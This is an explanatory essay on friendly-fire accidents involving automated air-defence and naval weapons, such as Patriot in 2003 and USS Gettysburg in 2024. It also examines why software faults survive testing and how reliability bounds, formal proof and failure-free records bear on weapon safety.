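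After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a screen for hours to catch something that almost never happens. They are also bad at keeping track of the wider situation when they have no active part in it, and without that awareness they can't tell a good engagement from a bad one. Because the machine handles the routine work, its supervisors get little practice, and when they have to act, they face the hardest cases with a minute or less to respond.

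The crew's trust in Patriot may have been quite rational, although Hawley calls the Army's trust in it naïve. Suppose that 99 of every 100 objects the computer labels as missiles are missiles. An operator who has one minute, and no information that the computer lacks, will do best by accepting every label, and will be wrong about one in 100. A human supervisor makes the system safer only by having information that the computer lacks, such as the flight plan of a returning Tornado, and enough time to use it. Hawley also found that the automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to change what the machine was about to do.

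He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. American rules have long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the term, and developers have claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. In 2005 the Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more control over firing, but that would have helped in 2003 only if they had also had better information.

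The Army now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its labels, but training has not become much longer. It has also added more checks to the chain of command. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, although there is often no time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile.

Hawley took part in the dispute he describes, and his account reflects well on him. But his warning dates from 1992 and was specifically about the automatic mode, so he isn't relying only on hindsight. A senior technician on the Army's inquiry told him that the old paper had predicted everything that happened.

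### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea, defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. It fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s from the carrier as they came in to land. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

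Much of the ship's equipment was unreliable that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators as saying that the IFF system sometimes displayed out-of-date information or failed to match its replies with the ship's other data. Link 16, the radio network that tells ships and aircraft where friendly forces are, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

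The crew saw two aircraft labeled "unknown" on their screens. They believed that all the friendly jets had landed, and they took these two for cruise missiles like the others that the Houthis had launched. According to TWZ, the watch team did not know that IFF was not working. The absence of a friendly reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment that asks for replies works, and the imaginary battery relies on the same assumption.

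The Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Sailors did not properly report the equipment failures up the chain of command. At one point a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but according to Air Force Times, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

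U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention software. The investigators did discuss the faulty systems, but held the captain mainly responsible. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes their judgement that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he too had failed by not assessing how much risk had built up in the group.

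At the press conference, a Navy officer said that the software problem with IFF existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and that the Navy had found it and worked to fix it. Another said that correcting Aegis since the shootdown had cost more than 55 million dollars. Many of the published investigation's conclusions are blacked out, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how much the software was to blame.

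### Cases with less evidence

In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun fired uncontrollably during a South African army exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Lin and colleagues cite it as a malfunction of a semi-autonomous weapon, and it is often mentioned in arguments about killer robots. An army spokesman said at the time that people assumed the problem was mechanical, while some press reports suggested a possible computer error. The accident shows that an automated gun can kill soldiers on its own side, but it is poor evidence about software because its cause is disputed.

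The 2026 war with Iran has produced several suspected cases of friendly fire, but the findings so far are mostly preliminary. Three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait on the third day of the war, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them. Kuwait opened its own investigation. In September, the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). If the preliminary account is right, the mistake was a pilot's rather than an automated battery's, and it shows that people also misidentify aircraft when no computer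 makes the decision.

On 9 March an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 civilians. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, studied video of the launch and pictures of the damage, and concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had flown over the neighbourhood. They think its explosion at low altitude did most of the damage. According to Military Times' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), Bahrain has admitted that a Patriot was involved but says it hit an Iranian drone. Neither account establishes whether the software was at fault.

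The United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter is thought to have hit it, but two days later Central Command had still announced no finding, according to Stephen N R, in *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*

### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow named *normal accident theory* in the 1980s, and the analysts Paul Scharre and John Borrie have since applied it to weapons. The theory is about systems that are both *complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and *tightly coupled*, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Such systems need central control because small mishaps spread fast, but they also need local control because only the people on the spot may understand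 what is going wrong. No organisation can fully satisfy both needs, so according to the theory, accidents are bound to happen eventually, however good the people are.

Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* noticed that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. The standard examples include the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These organisations listen to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, and try hard to learn from small failures. They move authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires, and experienced operators may bypass a procedure when following it would be dangerous. On this view, an accident is a sign that an organisation has lost some of these habits.

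Ding argues that both theories concentrate on what happens after a weapon enters service, but that the important decisions are made earlier, during procurement. The American military usually buys software by the *waterfall* method. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and the people who will use it try it out near the end, when it is too late and too expensive to change much.

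He sees three ways this causes accidents. First, users get confusing screens and controls. Hawley recalls an early Patriot console so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded the console anyway because it had already spent the money. Second, developers miss dangers that a user would have spotted, such as the long running times at Dhahran. Third, when users do report a problem, nobody can easily fix it.

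To test the idea, Ding traced the history of four accidents through declassified documents, archived discussions among engineers, and interviews with contractors and officers. He deliberately chose accidents that other writers use to illustrate the rival theories. He looked for known weaknesses that came from procurement, did not add complexity, and could not have been fixed by more training, because the rival theories would not predict these. He also looked for signs that procurement had caused the complexity or the poorly prepared crews that those theories blame.

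His cases include the Vincennes, the Patriots of 2003 and the destroyer John S. McCain, which turned sharply into the path of an oil tanker off Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let crew members in different parts of the ship take over the steering, and they became confused about who controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens instead of the mechanical throttles on older ships. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on control design, and when it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred the throttles. The McCain's crew were also exhausted and had too little training on the system.

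The remaining case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule flights out of Kabul, and more than 120,000 people escaped. Kessel Run builds programs in short cycles and shows them to users throughout. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, Kessel Run's engineers fixed it within 12 hours while talking to its users. Ding admits that this was a single mission, and that a planning error would have done less damage than a mistake by a missile battery.

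The table sets out what investigators ought to find if each explanation is right, and how the accidents compare.

| Explanation | What investigators should find | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | A combination of events that nobody foresaw, moving too fast to stop | The ghost track and the F/A-18; the changed track number on the Vincennes, if it happened | Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles |
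| High reliability | Poor training, unreported faults, junior people who don't speak up | The Gettysburg's time away from its group and its unreported IFF faults; the tired crew of the McCain | A Patriot crew with a minute to decide and no better information than the computer |
| Procurement | A known or easily discovered weakness that users could not get changed | Jaffe's climb indicator; Patriot's IFF; the McCain's touch screens | The Truman group's late planning and its silence after the first shot |

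Of these cases, the Tornado fits Ding's explanation best. The weakness was known and simple, pilots already feared it, and it stayed in the system from the tests to the war. The F/A-18 fits normal accident theory best, as Ding himself says, because the ghost track came from an interaction between radars that would have been difficult to discover during development. Hawley's account makes the fit closer, because a measure that commanders added for safety created another opportunity for misunderstanding.

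The Vincennes case is harder to classify. Ding thinks the software's designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers without warning the operator. He is probably right, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Jaffe's story also does not quite fit a theory that blames the exclusion of users, because he was an experienced operator and was in the room. RCA had the feedback it needed and ignored it. Earlier contact with users would not have been enough unless someone with authority had been willing to act on what they said.

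The Gettysburg investigation came out after Ding's study, so he could not have shaped his theory to fit it. On the whole, it supports the high-reliability view more than his, because the crew lacked practice with the rest of the group, didn't know the state of their own equipment and got no help from the people around them. But Ding would also expect a software fault that affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy paid to repair only after a shootdown. And a Perrow supporter could point to the number of things that went wrong within a few hours. The three explanations are compatible, and a single accident with many causes provides little evidence for choosing between them.

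### Could anyone have prevented them?

Officials said all four mishaps on the Truman's deployment were preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Hawley writes that the Patriot shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen". Both statements can be true. Some small change would have saved the aircraft in each accident, though such changes are easy to identify afterwards: an arrow on a display, a reminder of which mode the batteries were in, or a message that IFF was down.

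A fairer test is what people knew beforehand. By that standard, the Army could have prevented the loss of the Tornado, because its own testers had described the danger. The Navy could probably have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown too, since sailors knew that IFF kept breaking down, even though the people on watch did not. The ghost track accident was the least avoidable. Still, Hawley had been saying for a decade that the Army should not rely on automatic mode, and if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready would not have fired it. But semi-automatic mode was too slow to stop the ballistic missiles that Patriot was there to stop, so using it to avoid this accident would have weakened the defense against them.

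### What accidents alone cannot show

All three explanations rest largely on cases that somebody chose because of how they turned out. This is a serious problem for Ding's claim that waterfall development raises the risk. Suppose that 90 per cent of military systems come from waterfall projects, and that the method makes no difference at all to safety. If someone picks three accidents at random, the chance that all three involve waterfall systems is still

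*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729*

or nearly three in four. So the fact that the Vincennes, the Patriots and the McCain all had such software is hardly surprising. What one needs is a comparison:

*accidents per year of service with waterfall software ÷ accidents per year of service with software that users helped to develop*

If the ratio is well above one, Ding is right. Nobody has calculated it, and Kessel Run is only one system on the other side of the comparison. His histories are still valuable because they trace particular design decisions to operator mistakes, which a ratio could not do. They give good reason to think procurement contributed to these accidents, but they do not show how much safer a different method would be.

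Normal accident theory has a different weakness, which is that it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen. A system that runs for 30 years without an accident therefore does not refute the theory, even though an accident in the next year would seem to confirm it. Analysts also tend to wait until after a system fails to judge how complex and tightly coupled it was, and by then they know which connections mattered.

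Researchers who study high reliability, by contrast, began with organisations that had done well. An organisation may have a clean record because of its habits, luck or an easier job. Ding points out that much of this research covered peacetime work, such as flying from carriers outside combat, where safety competed less with other aims. The Truman is a nuclear-powered carrier, the type of ship on which the theory relies. On one deployment that included weeks of combat, it collided with a merchant ship and lost two jets in deck and hangar accidents, in addition to the one that the Gettysburg shot down.

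The Navy has better data for a comparison than any of these theorists have used. More than 30 of its surface warships took part in the recent fighting in the region, and the IFF fault was widespread, but only the Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft. This suggests that the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. The Navy could check whether the Gettysburg had in fact trained less with its group than the others, or had worse equipment. With only one shootdown, though, chance could also explain why it was this ship. Near-misses would supply many more cases, so it is a loss that the close calls between Patriots and friendly aircraft in 1991 survive only as anecdotes.

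## Why do faults survive testing and release?

Software does not wear out, so a program that fails in its tenth year of service either contained the fault when it was released or acquired it through a later change. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call software "pure design" because its failures always result from design mistakes. Every fault that causes trouble in service has therefore survived testing. Testers sometimes notice such a fault, as the Army's testers did when they saw that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, but many faults never appear in a test, largely for arithmetical reasons.

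### Too many cases to try

The surest way to find every fault would be to run the program on everything it could ever meet and check each answer. Suppose the imaginary battery's computer stores an object's speed, height and angle of descent as 16-bit numbers, each with 65,536 possible values, and also records whether a friendly reply has arrived. The number of different inputs is

*65,536 × 65,536 × 65,536 × 2 ≈ 563 trillion*

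A test rig that checked a million cases every second would need about 18 years to check every case for one object at one instant. To follow the object, the computer has to compare at least two radar sweeps, which squares the number of cases. The same rig would then need about ten million billion years.

The order of events adds more cases. If the tracking routine and the labelling routine each take 20 steps and share the same memory, their steps can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and the rig would need 38 hours to test them all. With 30 steps each, it would need 3,700 years. A thorough tester would also have to vary how long the machine had been running. At Dhahran, the same Scud on the same path would have stayed inside the range gate if the computer had been on for one hour instead of a hundred.

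Testing every combination may be possible for some small, simple systems, according to a defence reliability manual from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society. Testers have to choose a sample for anything larger.

Engineers in other fields also rely on samples, with good reason. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives the example of a car tyre. Nobody can test a tyre on every combination of surface, temperature and moisture, but engineers know from physics which of these matter, and they can expect a tyre that grips at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees to grip at 15. They cannot make the same assumption about software. The battery's routine for the angle of descent may be right for objects just to the left and right of the radar but wrong for one exactly overhead.

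Testers try to get around this by grouping inputs that the program should treat alike and testing a few from each group. This method finds many faults, but the groups are based on the tester's understanding of the program, and faults often occur where that understanding is wrong. A tester who doesn't know that "exactly overhead" needs its own group may never test it.

Sampling is especially weak evidence for some requirements. Tate and Sparrow, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, point out that an army can show that a marksman can hit a target at 400 metres by having one do it. It is much harder to show that an autonomous weapon will *never* shoot a civilian, and nobody tries to show this for an infantryman. Armies deal with that risk by selecting and training soldiers. If a machine makes the decision, the risk has to be dealt with in the design,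 and testers have to find evidence about catastrophes that nobody has thought of yet.

### Frequent faults go first

Suppose that a fault causes failures at an average rate of *r* per hour. If the failures come at random, the chance that the fault has still not shown itself after *T* hours of testing is

*e^(−rT)*

where *e* is about 2.718. After 1,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure every 10 hours has almost certainly appeared. A fault that causes one every 1,000 hours has a 37 per cent chance of still being hidden, and for one that appears every 100,000 hours the chance is 99 per cent. Another 1,000 hours of testing would reduce these figures to 14 and 98 per cent. The testers would be working just as hard as before and finding much less.

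Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a deterministic program fails unpredictably, because nobody knows which inputs it will receive or which of them will make it fail.

Edward Adams of IBM provided the classic evidence that real programs contain very rare faults. In 1984 he published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation.

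Customers could report such rare faults only because IBM had so many customers. If 5,000 computers run for a year, they accumulate 5,000 years of use, and at least one will probably encounter the fault. Weapons rarely accumulate operating time nearly that fast, and they accumulate even less of it in combat.

Ladkin concludes from Adams's figures that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. This seems to confuse faults with failures. A program might have 33 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and two that each cause one every ten years. The two frequent faults would together cause 0.2 failures a year, and the 33 rare ones 0.0066, about thirty times fewer. Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs comes from removing a small number of frequent faults early on, and Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, cite him for the finding that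 a small share of the hidden faults causes most failures in service. The very rare faults therefore have little effect on how often a program fails, but they matter for a weapon if one of them can do enormous harm.

Adams's evidence is also old and narrow. A contributor to the discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* calls Adams's data set "tiny", but adds that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had that information because it charged customers by machine time. No comparable data seem to be public for weapons software.

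In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball nevertheless give a general explanation for the pattern in Adams's data. A single fault's chance of surviving falls exponentially as testing goes on, but in his data the failure rate of a whole system fell only in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far. The paper shows that a large collection of faults with widely different rates will behave like this. While testers remove the faults that appear every hundred hours, almost all of those that appear every thousand or ten thousand hours remain, and each group takes about ten times as long to clear as the one before. To halve the failure rate, testers must double the total amount of testing.

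Brady and colleagues call their result a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes only the minimum number of faults needed for the program to pass the tests and leaves in every fault the tests don't reveal. In their experience, when one team tests a program until it rarely fails and then hands it to another, the second team often finds important faults quite quickly.

The number of faults that testers find is therefore a poor guide to how many remain. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system, divided into hundreds of modules. Nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. The likely reason is that testers had examined some modules thoroughly and others hardly at all, but the study could not confirm this because nobody had recorded the testing effort. An official who sees a low fault count for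 a weapon's targeting module should ask how much time testers spent examining it.

### A limit on what remains

In 1996 two British safety engineers worked out how bad the remaining faults could be. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, begin with one fault of rate *r*, which somebody corrects as soon as it causes a failure. After *T* hours of use it can do harm only if it is still there. Its average contribution to the failure rate is therefore its own rate multiplied by its chance of having survived:

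*r × e^(−rT)*

If *r* is large, the fault has almost certainly gone. If *r* is tiny, the fault is probably still there but rarely does anything. The worst case lies in between. To find it, one sets the slope of the expression to zero:

*e^(−rT) × (1 − rT) = 0, so r = 1/T*

The most troublesome fault is thus one that appears, on average, once in a period as long as all the use so far. Putting *r* = 1/*T* back into the expression gives its contribution, 1/(*eT*). No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate. A program that began with *N* faults therefore has a failure rate of at most

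*N / (eT)*

The table shows how different faults compare after 10,000 hours.

| Average gap between failures from one fault (hours) | Chance that the fault remains | Average contribution (failures per million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1.0 |

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the bound is 100 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. So after nearly fourteen months of running day and night, with every discovered fault repaired at once, the program could still fail as often as about once every eleven days under this theory.

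A real program should do better than this worst case, because it would reach the bound only if all 100 faults had the same rate of one failure per 10,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four, which would mean a failure roughly every seven weeks. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a milder bound from a more realistic spread of rates. They also checked the original theory against an experiment in which three versions of a program ran side by side on random inputs. The versions contained 31 different faults, and most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required.

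Air-defence batteries spend most of their time waiting, so counting engagements may be more useful than counting hours. Bishop (2002) showed that nearly the same formula works with tests in place of hours. After 10,000 simulated engagements, with each fault repaired as it appeared, the chance of failure in the next engagement is below about 0.37 per cent.

Using the bound requires knowing *N*, the number of faults at the start. Ladkin reports a view among specialists in 2004 that good practice left fewer than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best results he knew of came from Praxis, a British company, which achieved 0.22 defects per thousand lines on a system that advises on helicopter landings on ships and 0.04 on a smart-card project. If a million-line weapon program had one fault per thousand lines, the bound after 10,000 hours would be a failure every 27 hours. At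 the smart-card project's rate, it would be one every 680 hours. Both estimates may be too optimistic, since defect counts include only defects that have been found.

The bound also depends on how people use and repair the software. The mix of inputs must stay the same, so that each fault keeps causing failures at the same rate. Somebody must notice and correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, without making any other fault more likely to appear. Bishop and Bloomfield say these assumptions best fit simple, mass-produced software that is easy to repair and has many different users. They fit a weapon in wartime poorly, because its characteristics are nearly the opposite.

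### What war does to the assumptions

When fighting starts, the operational profile changes. Suppose one of the battery's faults causes a failure only when a damaged aircraft with a dead transponder crosses the path of a missile. On exercises this happens once in a million hours, so the fault has a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 hours of testing. If this becomes a thousand times more common in war, the fault will cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours. Its contribution to the failure rate will then be about 27 times the bound's maximum for any one fault.

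How much a shift in inputs matters depends on the mistakes in the program. A 2026 experiment on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code ran generated missile-detection programs on differently distributed inputs. Some changes in distribution raised the failure rate to 3.7 or 3.9 times its original level, while the choice of random numbers mattered much less. With other coding mistakes, the rate could have fallen. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the events that set off hidden faults change over time, even without a war.

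Bishop and Bloomfield were fairly unconcerned about shifts of this kind. If a program passes through several modes of use in turn, it has a burst of failures each time it enters a new one, but the original bound holds again once it has spent long enough in every mode. That is reassuring for an office program, but in a war the burst may matter most, because the battery's first hours of combat are its first hours in that mode, so *T* is effectively close to zero.

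An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing inputs that cause failures, which the calculation treats as random. If an enemy discovers that the battery cannot follow an object passing exactly overhead, it will send every missile exactly overhead, and a fault that was too rare to find in testing will appear in every attack.

Repairs can also add faults. In the theory, a new fault's running time is counted from when the repair is installed, so a patch delivered just before a battle has almost none. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this averages out over the long run, but an army under attack cannot wait that long. Adams weighed the same danger for IBM's customers. He thought that once a program had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer did better to repair most faults after they caused trouble than to install every correction in advance. That advice doesn't transfer well to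 weapons, because their first failure may kill people, and the crew at Dhahran needed its correction before the failure.

Engineers also have to work out what caused a failure, which is hard when the equipment keeps no record. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if engineers need to see a fault cause *d* failures before they can repair it, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes *d* times as high. If they need to see five, the 100-fault program could fail as often as every 54 hours, instead of every 272.

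Finally, armed forces keep connecting systems that their makers developed separately. Twenty systems form 190 possible pairs, and a new version of any one system may not work properly with any of the other 19. Reusing well-tested parts helps less than one might hope. Brady and colleagues calculate that the new code will then dominate the failure rate, and this code is often what joins the old parts.

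### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats from two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off the coast of California. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

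A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and third-party autonomy software. This explanation rests on one unnamed source, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. If so, each product could have passed its maker's tests and still misbehaved when connected to the other. In April the Navy's drone-boat unit had praised a demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats as "a major step forward". The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, without saying why. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

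The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, another American maker of autonomous weapons, had failed during a Navy exercise in May. It also reported that a ground test had damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury jet drone. Anduril replied that the purpose of testing is to find failures.

War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* made this case in 2023, after newspapers spread a false story about a simulated drone that killed its own operator. The article argues that even if the story had been true, the simulation would have served its purpose by exposing a dangerous behaviour before anyone built the weapon. Developers should then fix the problem, or abandon the project if they can't. If every failure leads to demands for a halt, developers will become less open about them.

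This is partly right, since a trial without failures may just have been too easy, and Fenton and Neil's modules suggest that finding many faults early can be a good sign. But a company can't count both failures and successes as evidence that its product is sound. Outsiders need to know whether the time between failures grows as testing continues, under conditions at least as hard as before. Neither the Navy nor the firms have published figures that would show this.

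In July 2026 the US Army held its Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, to test whether drones, AI and a new command network could work together. Anduril is one of several companies building the network, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Geekweek's *Ćwiczenia USA. Test pokazał ograniczenia nowych technologii*, which draws on American press reports, describes equipment overheating at about 43 degrees Celsius and soldiers cooling their satellite terminals with wet T-shirts. Drone batteries caused trouble, some devices ran for less time than their makers had promised, and hills and crowded radio frequencies cut the links to the drones.

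None of these is a software fault, so they aren't evidence that complex code is unpredictable. Heat and distance are also more like the conditions in the tyre example, because a terminal that fails at 43 degrees will probably fail at 45, so a few tests reveal a lot. Geekweek reports that the software side of NGC2 made significant progress in the same exercise. The commander of the division that tested it called the network ready but unfinished, and the Army still plans to give it to a first large formation by the end of 2027.

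Hardware and software failures cannot be fully separated, because software has to respond when hardware fails. Soldiers at Fort Irwin still had to control flights and restore lost connections for drones that their makers describe as autonomous. The terrain caused the problem if a hill blocked the radio signal, but the drone's response to losing the signal should have been specified before the exercise.

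### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every input, much as a proof about triangles covers all triangles without anyone measuring them. Engineers write the specification in a formal language and then prove that the code satisfies it, usually with a computer checking each step.

The best-known example is seL4, a *kernel*, the central program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein's team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code obey its specification. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team found well over a hundred faults that earlier testing and use had not revealed. The proof assumed that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. For some processors, researchers have since extended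 the proof to the machine instructions, so it no longer depends on the compiler being correct. They have also proved that the kernel can stop one program from reading or altering another's data.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project, which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers were given control of a less important part of its computer and failed to reach the flight controls from there. The project had proved only some critical parts of the helicopter's software correct, and it used seL4 to isolate the rest so that a fault or intrusion there could not spread. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, aims to make such proofs practical for engineers who do not specialise in them.

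A mathematical proof holds for every input, however rare and even if an enemy chose it, so it addresses two of the problems that war creates for testing. It can also establish that something will never happen, which no number of tests can do. Ladkin writes that rigorous mathematical methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error and have no known technical problem, though even they can't support a claim that a system will almost never fail dangerously.

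Proof is limited partly by the effort it takes. At the same effort per line, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, although later proofs may well take less. Engineers must also repair the proof each time they change the code. HACMS therefore concentrated on small parts, which is probably the right strategy for weapons too. In the battery, a proved kernel could guarantee that a fault in the maintenance software never reaches the launcher, but it could not show that the labelling routine can tell a missile from an aircraft.

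The deeper limitation, as Mills (1993) insisted in *Zero-Defect Software*, is that a program can be correct only relative to a specification. Mills also wanted engineers to test software under conditions typical of its actual use before certifying it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a proof of the code shows that the program satisfies the specification, S, but the domain assumptions, K, remain assumptions. Even if engineers proved the battery's code correct, the battery would still shoot down the crippled bomber, because that is what its specification requires.

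The Patriot's clock illustrates the value and limits of proof. Suppose engineers had tried to prove that the computed time is never wrong by more than 0.03 seconds. They would have failed, because the error grows with every tick. To complete the proof, they would have had to correct the arithmetic or add the condition that nobody runs the computer for more than about eight and a half hours. Either way, they would have documented the danger years before the Gulf War, including the time limit that the Army later left out of its message. But with the condition added, the proof would have been valid without revealing that crews in Saudi Arabia were leaving their computers on for days.

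## What does a long record without failure prove?

Before the Titan launch, managers cut back their checks on the software partly because it had caused no trouble. A clean record is evidence, but usually weaker than people assume.

Suppose the air-defence battery has a chance *p* of a serious failure each time an army deploys it. The chance that one deployment goes well is 1 − *p*. If deployments are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *n* of them go well is

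*(1 − p)^n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 1,000, the result is 0.905. An army could therefore deploy a battery with a dangerous fault 1,000 times and still have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

| True chance of failure per deployment | Chance of no failure in 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5.0% |
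| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |

After a thousand deployments without a failure, the army can be confident that the battery fails less often than once in a hundred deployments. But it can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

Flights by aircraft running the same software also may not be independent trials. When the F-22s crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed together because they all ran the same software and met the same condition. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If a dozen aircraft with the same software fly the same route on the same day, their flights are closer to one trial than to twelve.

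### The rule of three

One can turn the question round and ask how bad the battery could be, given its clean record. A common convention is to find the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A thousand deployments without a failure thus give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 in 1,000. One failure among them would raise that bound only to about 4.7 in 1,000.

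Weapons are often used in very few real engagements. Patriot had 11 or 12 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If another system completed 12 engagements without a mistake, the exact calculation would give an upper bound of 22 per cent on its error rate. (The rule of three gives 25 per cent because it is slightly too high when *n* is small.) The army could not rule out a rate of one mistake in five engagements. To support a claim of one mistake in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 engagements without a mistake.

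*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. The calculation above shows something slightly different, which is that if *p* were more than 3/*n*, a record without failure would occur less than one time in twenty. Calculating the probability that the battery is safe also requires a judgement about *p* made before the record began.

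### Even odds of lasting as long again

Bayesian statistics makes that opinion explicit. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which assigns a weight to each possible failure rate. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the observed record, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show that after a system has run for *t* hours without failure, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing (Littlewood 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

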